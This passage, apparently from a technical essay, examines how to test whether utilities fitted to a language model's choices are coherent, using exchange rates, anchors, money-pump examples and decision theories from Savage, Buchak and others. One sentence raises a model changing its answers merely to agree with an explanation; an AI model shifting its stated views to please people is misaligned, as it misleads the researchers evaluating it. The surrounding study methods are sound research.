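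A separate experiment compared the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, and its plot needs an axis from 0.00001 to 1,000. A rate of 100,000 to 1 would require a difference in b of 5.8 at a steepness of 0.5, which is almost the entire range from −3 to 3, but only 1.2 at a steepness of 0.1. The most extreme rates therefore probably come from goods with nearly flat curves, which also magnify errors the most. On such a curve, the model hardly distinguishes between small and large quantities, so a rate of 100,000 to 1 may reflect its insensitivity to numbers more than how it values the people involved.

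Two goods have no single exchange rate if their curves differ in steepness. For example, if b is the same for both, but a is 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, then one unit of X is worth one unit of Y, but 100 units of Y are worth only about 40 units of X.

Wording affects exchange rates too. In a later application of the method to demographic groups, the rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" were far apart, although both labels refer to the same people. The difference can't reflect how much the model values that group, so it must come from the wording or from what the wording implies about the speaker or the situation. These labels are unusually loaded, and neutral synonyms would probably differ less. A study of exchange rates could include two neutral synonyms for each group and use the gap between them to estimate how much wording might contribute to the other gaps.

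Exchange rates can also test whether the utility of a general outcome is the average of the utilities of its instances. On the logarithmic scale, the utility of "one person from either Japan or the United States is saved", with even odds, should be halfway between the utilities for the two countries. If ten American lives are worth one Japanese life, the general outcome's rate is the geometric mean of 1 and 10, so about 3.2 lives of unspecified nationality are worth one Japanese life. But if the model's choices between gambles depend on the number of lives rather than its logarithm, with each American life worth a tenth of a Japanese one, an unspecified life is worth (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55 Japanese lives, and the rate is about 1.8. The curvature of the utility scale therefore changes the predicted rate for the general outcome, even though it doesn't affect the rates between individual countries.

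The most direct way to check a published rate is to ask the model to compare the outcomes themselves. If GPT-4o trades ten American lives for one Japanese life, its answers should split about evenly between those two outcomes, favour one Japanese life over five American lives, and favour twenty American lives over one Japanese life. This check doesn't use a logarithmic curve, so it shows whether the rate describes the model's actual choices or results from the fit. One reader of the study objected that GPT-4o might not apply the same rate when advising a charity, which this check doesn't test.

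### Fitting both levels together

The safest way to test averaging is to include the general outcomes and their instances in one fit, linked by *anchors*, which are unrelated outcomes that stay in the set whatever else changes. The thirty or so shared outcomes in the test protocol can serve as anchors if they meet some further requirements:

- They should be specific, so that their own noise is low.
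- Neighbouring anchors should be close enough that the model prefers the better one in roughly 75 to 90 percent of answers. No part of the scale then depends on choices near 0 or 100 percent.
- They should extend beyond the best and worst instances. If the worst instance is one death, the set could include an accident that kills three people.

The schedule of comparisons should be fixed instead of adaptive, so that adding near-duplicates doesn't reduce the number of comparisons with the anchors. Comparing one general outcome and its three instances with thirty anchors requires 120 pairs, or 2,400 answers at twenty per pair. Comparing all the anchors with each other adds 435 pairs, but the researcher needs these only once, however many general outcomes are tested. A few explicit lotteries between anchors let the researcher check for curvature. The researcher can then report the averaging error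 as a share of the distance between two named anchors, which doesn't change when the rest of the set does.

If two separate fits share some anchors, the researcher can convert one scale to the other. In the first example of this section, the outcomes at −2 and 0 appear in both sets. They are 1.22 apart in the set of three and 1.68 apart in the larger set, so the researcher multiplies distances on the larger set's scale by 0.73. The ten versions of the best outcome are 1.68 above the middle outcome, which converts to 1.22, the score of the original. A straight line always fits two anchors perfectly. With more anchors, the researcher can check whether a straight line fits them all. A systematic bend would mean that the finer outcomes have changed the spacing of the scale as well as its unit.

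Mazeika and colleagues checked whether fitted utilities stay the same when the prompt changes in language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels, or when it follows a long software log. The correlations were high, but none of these checks changed the set of outcomes. Correlation is also a weak test here, because two scales can correlate highly and still place the average of different outcomes at different points. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 10 have a correlation of 0.96 with their squares, but squaring the average of different numbers never gives the average of their squares.

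A direct test of granularity would replace an outcome unrelated to harm, such as the kayak, with ten kinds of kayak and refit the utilities. After conversion through the anchors, the utilities of "a person is harmed" and its instances should match their earlier values within their standard errors. If they don't, the set of outcomes doesn't determine the scale well enough for an averaging test, and the researcher needs more comparisons with the anchors before adding the ten injuries.

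## Does a failed test show that a model is incoherent?

A general outcome's fitted utility may still differ from the average over its instances after a researcher has ruled out wrong weights, a curved scale and a mixture of orderings. Whether this makes the model incoherent depends on the kind of failure. Decision theorists often judge an agent's coherence by whether a trader could exploit it, making it pay for nothing using only trades that it prefers to make. By this standard, a breach of the range condition is the most serious failure. A mismatch inside the range is harder to exploit, and some theories of rational choice permit it.

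### Exploiting a breach of the range condition

Imagine a model that buys and sells things for a user and has these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A boat | 3.6 |
| A bicycle | 3.3 |
| A sailing dinghy | 3 |
| A rowing boat | 2 |
| A kayak | 1 |

If these are the only kinds of boat, "a boat" breaches the range condition because the model ranks it above its best instance. The model starts with a bicycle, and trades it and $5 for a trader's sealed voucher for a boat. The voucher turns out to be for a kayak. The model prefers the bicycle to a kayak, so it pays another $5 to swap back, and now has its old bicycle and $10 less. The same would have happened with a rowing boat or a dinghy, so the trader is certain to profit and can repeat the trades.

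The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a *money pump* that works in a similar way on agents whose preferences form a cycle. The only addition in the voucher case is that the agent has to learn what the voucher contains.

A model can also be exploited if it ranks a general outcome below the worst of its instances. Suppose "a boat" had a utility of 0.5, a skateboard 0.8, and every specific boat more than 0.8. A model that owned the voucher would pay to swap it for the skateboard. The trader could then open the voucher, and the model would pay again to swap the skateboard for the boat it named. The model could have had that boat for free by opening the voucher itself.

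Both tricks work only if the model makes every trade it prefers and each gap in utility is worth more than $5. Opening the voucher must change only what the model believes about its contents, not how much it likes kayaks or bicycles. The model also must not look ahead. A *sophisticated* chooser, which predicts its own later choices and plans around them, would foresee paying to get the bicycle back and would decline the voucher.

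Looking ahead saves the money but creates another problem. If a sophisticated model already owned the voucher, it might pay to keep it sealed, because after opening it the model would end up with a bicycle, which it likes less than "a boat". An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information. A *resolute* chooser would accept the voucher and stick to its plan of keeping the boat, but it would then own something it likes less than the bicycle it gave up.

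Many outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, such as an asteroid impact, can't be traded, but the preferences still conflict. The model would rather learn that the general outcome happened than that some alternative did, yet it would rather learn of the alternative than of any specific version of the outcome.

Noise can also cost a model money. Suppose the three boats are equally likely and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the effect of the fees, the model in the table makes both losing trades in about 52 percent of attempts. A model that correctly valued "a boat" at 2 would still make both trades in about 8 percent. Losses are evidence of a breach only if they exceed what noise alone would produce.

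### Exploiting a mismatch inside the range

Now suppose that "a boat" has a utility of 2.6, while its instances are equally likely and have an average utility of 2. Opening the voucher no longer guarantees a loss, because the model may get a dinghy and be better off. The trader has to exploit the wording instead. The model starts with a scooter, which has a utility of 2.3, and pays to swap it for the voucher. The trader then describes the unopened voucher as "an equal chance of a kayak, a rowing boat or a dinghy". If the model values this description at 2, it pays to get the scooter back.

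This works only if the model doesn't notice that it is valuing the same voucher in two ways. It must also believe the boats are equally likely. If it thinks the probabilities are 10 percent for a kayak, 20 for a rowing boat and 70 for a dinghy, the correct average is 2.6, and it will reject the trader's description as false.

With several overlapping general outcomes, the trader doesn't need to know the agent's beliefs. Take the agent from the weather example (rainy 0, cloudy 1, sunny 3) that failed the odds-product test because it valued "rainy or sunny" at 0.6. Suppose a unit of utility is worth a dollar to this agent, and it will buy or sell conditional bets at its values for the three pairs. A bet on "rainy or sunny" then costs $0.60 and pays nothing if it rains and $3 if it is sunny. If it is cloudy, the buyer gets the $0.60 back. The table shows the trader's profit:

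| Trader's bets | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1 bet on "rainy or sunny" at $0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | +2.40 |
| Sells 2.08 bets on "rainy or cloudy" at $0.375 | +0.78 | −1.30 | 0 |
| Sells 1.85 bets on "cloudy or sunny" at $1.80 | 0 | +1.48 | −2.22 |
| Total | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The trader gains $0.18 whatever the weather. At the consistent price of about $0.857 for "rainy or sunny", no combination of these bets would guarantee a profit. The agent again fails to notice an equivalence. It regards each bet as fair, but together they amount to giving the trader $0.18, which it would refuse to do if asked directly.

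### Explaining the equivalence to the model

Savage's theory doesn't allow for such oversights. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) explains that Savage described an idealised person who may lack facts but always sees everything the known facts imply. People and language models aren't like this, so it matters what a model does once it sees the equivalence.

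A researcher can put both descriptions of the voucher in one prompt, explain why they are equivalent, and repeat the comparisons with the scooter. If the model now gives both descriptions the same value, its earlier answers contained a mistake by its own standards. If it accepts the equivalence but still prefers "a boat" to the scooter and the scooter to the equal chances, its preferences conflict, and the trader could exploit it even after explaining the trick. The model may also dispute the equivalence because it disagrees about the weights on different kinds of boat, for example if it thinks that most boats are dinghies.

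A model might change its answers merely to agree with the explanation. As a control, the researcher could give it a false explanation, such as that "a boat" means an equal chance of a kayak or a cruise ship, and see whether it changes its answers to fit that too.

A model that genuinely corrects itself in one conversation can still fall for the same trick in the next if it has no memory between them. A trader could therefore exploit it indefinitely, even though it would correct itself whenever someone explained the problem. For this reason, when two wordings of the same problem lead a model to violate an axiom, Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, counts the violation in full for evaluation and training.

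### Savage's small worlds

Other theories give a model different reasons to depart from the averaging condition. Savage assigns utility to consequences that specify everything the agent cares about, so in his theory a general outcome is more like a gamble than a consequence.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, discusses this problem in terms of *small worlds*, the simplified situations in which people make decisions. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm region, and he would regret buying either car if an illness in the family left him short of money. Savage concludes that these apparently certain results, like any consequence in a small world, are really acts in the "grand world", which includes all these uncertainties.

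This doesn't by itself excuse a mismatch, because Savage's theory also values a gamble at its expected utility. But it does make it harder to find the right weights. Savage shows that choices in a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still imply the wrong probabilities. If the choices are bets with a better and a worse prize, the probability they imply for an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × (expected advantage of the better prize, given B) / (its expected advantage overall)

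where P(B) is what the person believes. Suppose Jones thinks that a warm summer and a cold one are equally likely. A convertible is worth 9 more than no car in a warm summer but only 3 more in a cold one, or 6 more on average. His bets then imply a probability of 0.5 × 9 / 6 = 75 percent for a warm summer.

If a holiday is worth 8 to Jones in a warm summer and 2 in a cold one, and he thinks the two are equally likely, he should value "a summer holiday" at 5. A researcher who inferred the weights from his bets would expect 6.5 and wrongly conclude that he was inconsistent. Researchers could make the same mistake with a model's bets on injuries if winning a prize is worth less to the model when someone has died.

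Savage's proof also requires that every consequence be possible in every state of the world. Gaifman and Liu object that nobody can arrive by plane in a state where the flight is cancelled. A test based on Savage's theory may therefore offer a model impossible options, and erratic answers to those are poor evidence of incoherence. Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and a list of outcomes ranging from kayaks to asteroid impacts is too broad to count as one.

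### Giving bad instances extra weight

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory (2013) permits mismatches even when the weights are right. Like expected utility, it starts from the worst instance and adds the value of each step up to a better one. But instead of multiplying each step by the probability p of getting at least that far, it multiplies by r(p), where the function r reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². For "a person is harmed", with probabilities of 0.05 for death, 0.25 for a broken arm and 0.70 for a bruise, this gives

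−20 + 0.95² × 16 + 0.70² × 3 = −4.09

This is 1.39 below the expected utility, although the agent's preferences are rational on Buchak's theory. A researcher could test this explanation for a model by estimating r from lotteries with stated chances and checking whether the same r predicts the utilities of the general outcomes. Aversion to unknown odds would also lower the utilities of the general outcomes, but not those of the lotteries.

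Risk-weighting also makes the result depend on how finely the instances are divided. Suppose the cautious agent first values "a serious injury", which covers broken arms and deaths, and then treats it as a single instance of harm. Given a serious injury, the probability of a broken arm is 5/6, so its value is −20 + (5/6)² × 16 = −8.89. The value of "a person is harmed" becomes −8.89 + 0.70² × 7.89 = −5.02 instead of −4.09. A researcher who uses general outcomes as instances therefore needs to know whether the agent calculates the value of harm directly from the individual injuries or groups some of them first.

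*Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) notes that Buchak's formula never values a lottery above its best prize. The formula also never values a lottery below its worst prize. But these bounds guarantee the range condition only if the prizes are fully specified. Suppose a general outcome has two equally likely instances, where one has a certain utility of 4 and the other has an even chance of 0 or 16. With r(p) = p², the uncertain instance is also worth 0.5² × 16 = 4. The general outcome has a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 4 and a quarter chance of 16, so it is worth 0.75² × 4 + 0.25² × 12 = 3, less than either instance.

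An agent with these values would pay to swap the general outcome for something worth 3.5, and then pay again to swap that for whichever instance had occurred. Defenders of such theories often reply that a rational agent would stick to its original plan. Others see the loss as a reason to reject these theories. The *weighted linear utility theory* of Bottomley and Williamson (2024) avoids this particular problem. It lets attitudes to risk vary with the stakes, but requires an agent that values two options equally to place the same value on a random choice between them.

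### Value that depends on what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson keep Jeffrey's averaging but let the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened instead. In one of their examples, a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal need and equal rights to treatment. Many people would rather the hospital held a fair lottery than gave the kidney outright to either patient. If giving it outright to either patient is worth 4 and the lottery is worth 6, the lottery seems better than both of its possible results.

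But "Ann receives the kidney" leaves out that Bob had a chance. The instances of the lottery are "Ann wins the kidney in a fair lottery" and "Bob wins the kidney in a fair lottery". If each is worth 6, their average is 6, and the lottery meets both the averaging condition and the range condition. The money pump also fails, because once Ann has won, the agent doesn't want to pay to switch to giving her the kidney outright.

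This reply could let a defender excuse any inconsistency by adding something to the description of an outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson limit the additions to explicit claims about what would have happened under other conditions, and still require preferences among these richer outcomes to satisfy Jeffrey's axioms. For a language model, a researcher can separately fit a utility for "Ann wins the kidney in a fair lottery". If it is no higher than the utility for giving her the kidney outright, the explanation fails.

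This defence works better for explicit lotteries than for ordinary general outcomes. "A person breaks an arm" already implies that a person is harmed, so adding that fact to the instance changes nothing. In a lottery, however, winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain £2,400 than for someone who probably would have won nothing anyway. A mismatch in the test that appears only when the prompt states the chances could have this kind of cause.

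### Passing on only one level of detail

Andrews, an economist at MIT, looks at the question from the other side and asks what a passed test establishes. He proposes tests based on theorems that identify exactly which sets of answers a rational agent could give:

- By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss.
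- By Afriat's theorem, purchases at different prices fit some utility function if and only if they satisfy a condition that rules out certain cycles.
- A theorem by Echenique and Saito covers beliefs and utilities together, for investments whose payoff depends on which state of the world occurs. Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models.

If a model passes a theorem's test, some agent that is rational in that theorem's sense would have given exactly the same answers, so no further test of those answers can prove the model irrational in that sense. Andrews stresses that the model's goals could still be terrible.

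The guarantee covers only the answers the researcher collected. The model with the bicycle could pass one test on bicycles, dinghies, rowing boats and kayaks, and another on general outcomes such as "a boat" and "a bicycle". Neither test would include all the choices that conflict.

Even combining the two sets isn't enough. The ranking of a boat, a bicycle, a dinghy, a rowing boat and a kayak, in that order, contains no cycle, and some utility function fits it perfectly. The conflict appears only if the test includes the fact that every boat is a dinghy, a rowing boat or a kayak. For probabilities, Andrews builds such facts in by starting from exclusive basic events and combining them into larger ones. A similar test for utilities would require, for every general outcome C,

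Σ P(cᵢ) × [U(cᵢ) − U(C)] = 0

which is the averaging condition with everything on one side. Once the utilities are known, a computer can search for a single set of positive probabilities that solves all these equations. If none exists, some combination of conditional bets, like those on the weather, can lose the agent money but never gain it any. With noisy utilities, the researcher would look for the smallest overall error instead of an exact solution.

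A pass is also weaker evidence of coherence when the questions are less demanding. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means consistent purchases, and did better than people in comparable experiments. But the model chose between only two goods at a time, across a fairly small number of budgets. Andrews also says that the evidence that larger models are more coherent is contested, because Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) later found substantial incoherence in stress tests.

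### Which uses of fitted utilities a failure undermines

Researchers use fitted utilities to rank outcomes, calculate trade-offs and predict what a model will do. Most failures of the averaging test leave intact the ranking of outcomes described at the same level of detail. For example, a model's utility for "a person is harmed" can differ from the average for specific harms while its ranking of bruises, broken arms and deaths remains stable.

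| Failure | Ranking within one level | Trade-offs across levels | Predictions of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the range condition | Intact | Even the direction can be wrong | The model may reverse its choice whatever details it learns |
| Failed odds-product test | Intact | No single set of weights links the levels | Choices depend on how the options group the instances |
| Mismatch that survives an explanation | Intact | Wrong by the size of the mismatch, unless a theory such as Buchak's accounts for it | Reliable only for the level of detail in the test |
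| Mismatch that disappears after an explanation | Intact | Usable after refitting with the explanation | Quick and considered choices need separate predictions |
| Curved scale | Intact | Averages are wrong, but direct comparisons hold | Good for ordinary choices, poor for gambles |
| Pooled orderings | Doubtful for outcomes with similar utilities | Doubtful | Good for majority choices, poor for single answers |

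Inconsistency most affects trade-offs between a general outcome and a specific one. In the earlier exchange of lives of unspecified nationality for one Japanese life, a mismatch of 0.5 in the utility of the unspecified life changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 2.7 if the steepness is 0.5. Comparisons between countries are safer when every option names a country.

Which utility better predicts a model's choice depends on how much the model knows when it acts. An agent might choose a plan after reading that "some users will be harmed" and find out later what the injuries are. The general outcome's utility better predicts whether the agent adopts the plan, and the utilities of the specific injuries better predict whether it continues once it learns what they are. If the general outcome ranks above all its instances, the agent could adopt the plan and then abandon it whichever injury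 it learns about, so a developer would need to test both decisions.
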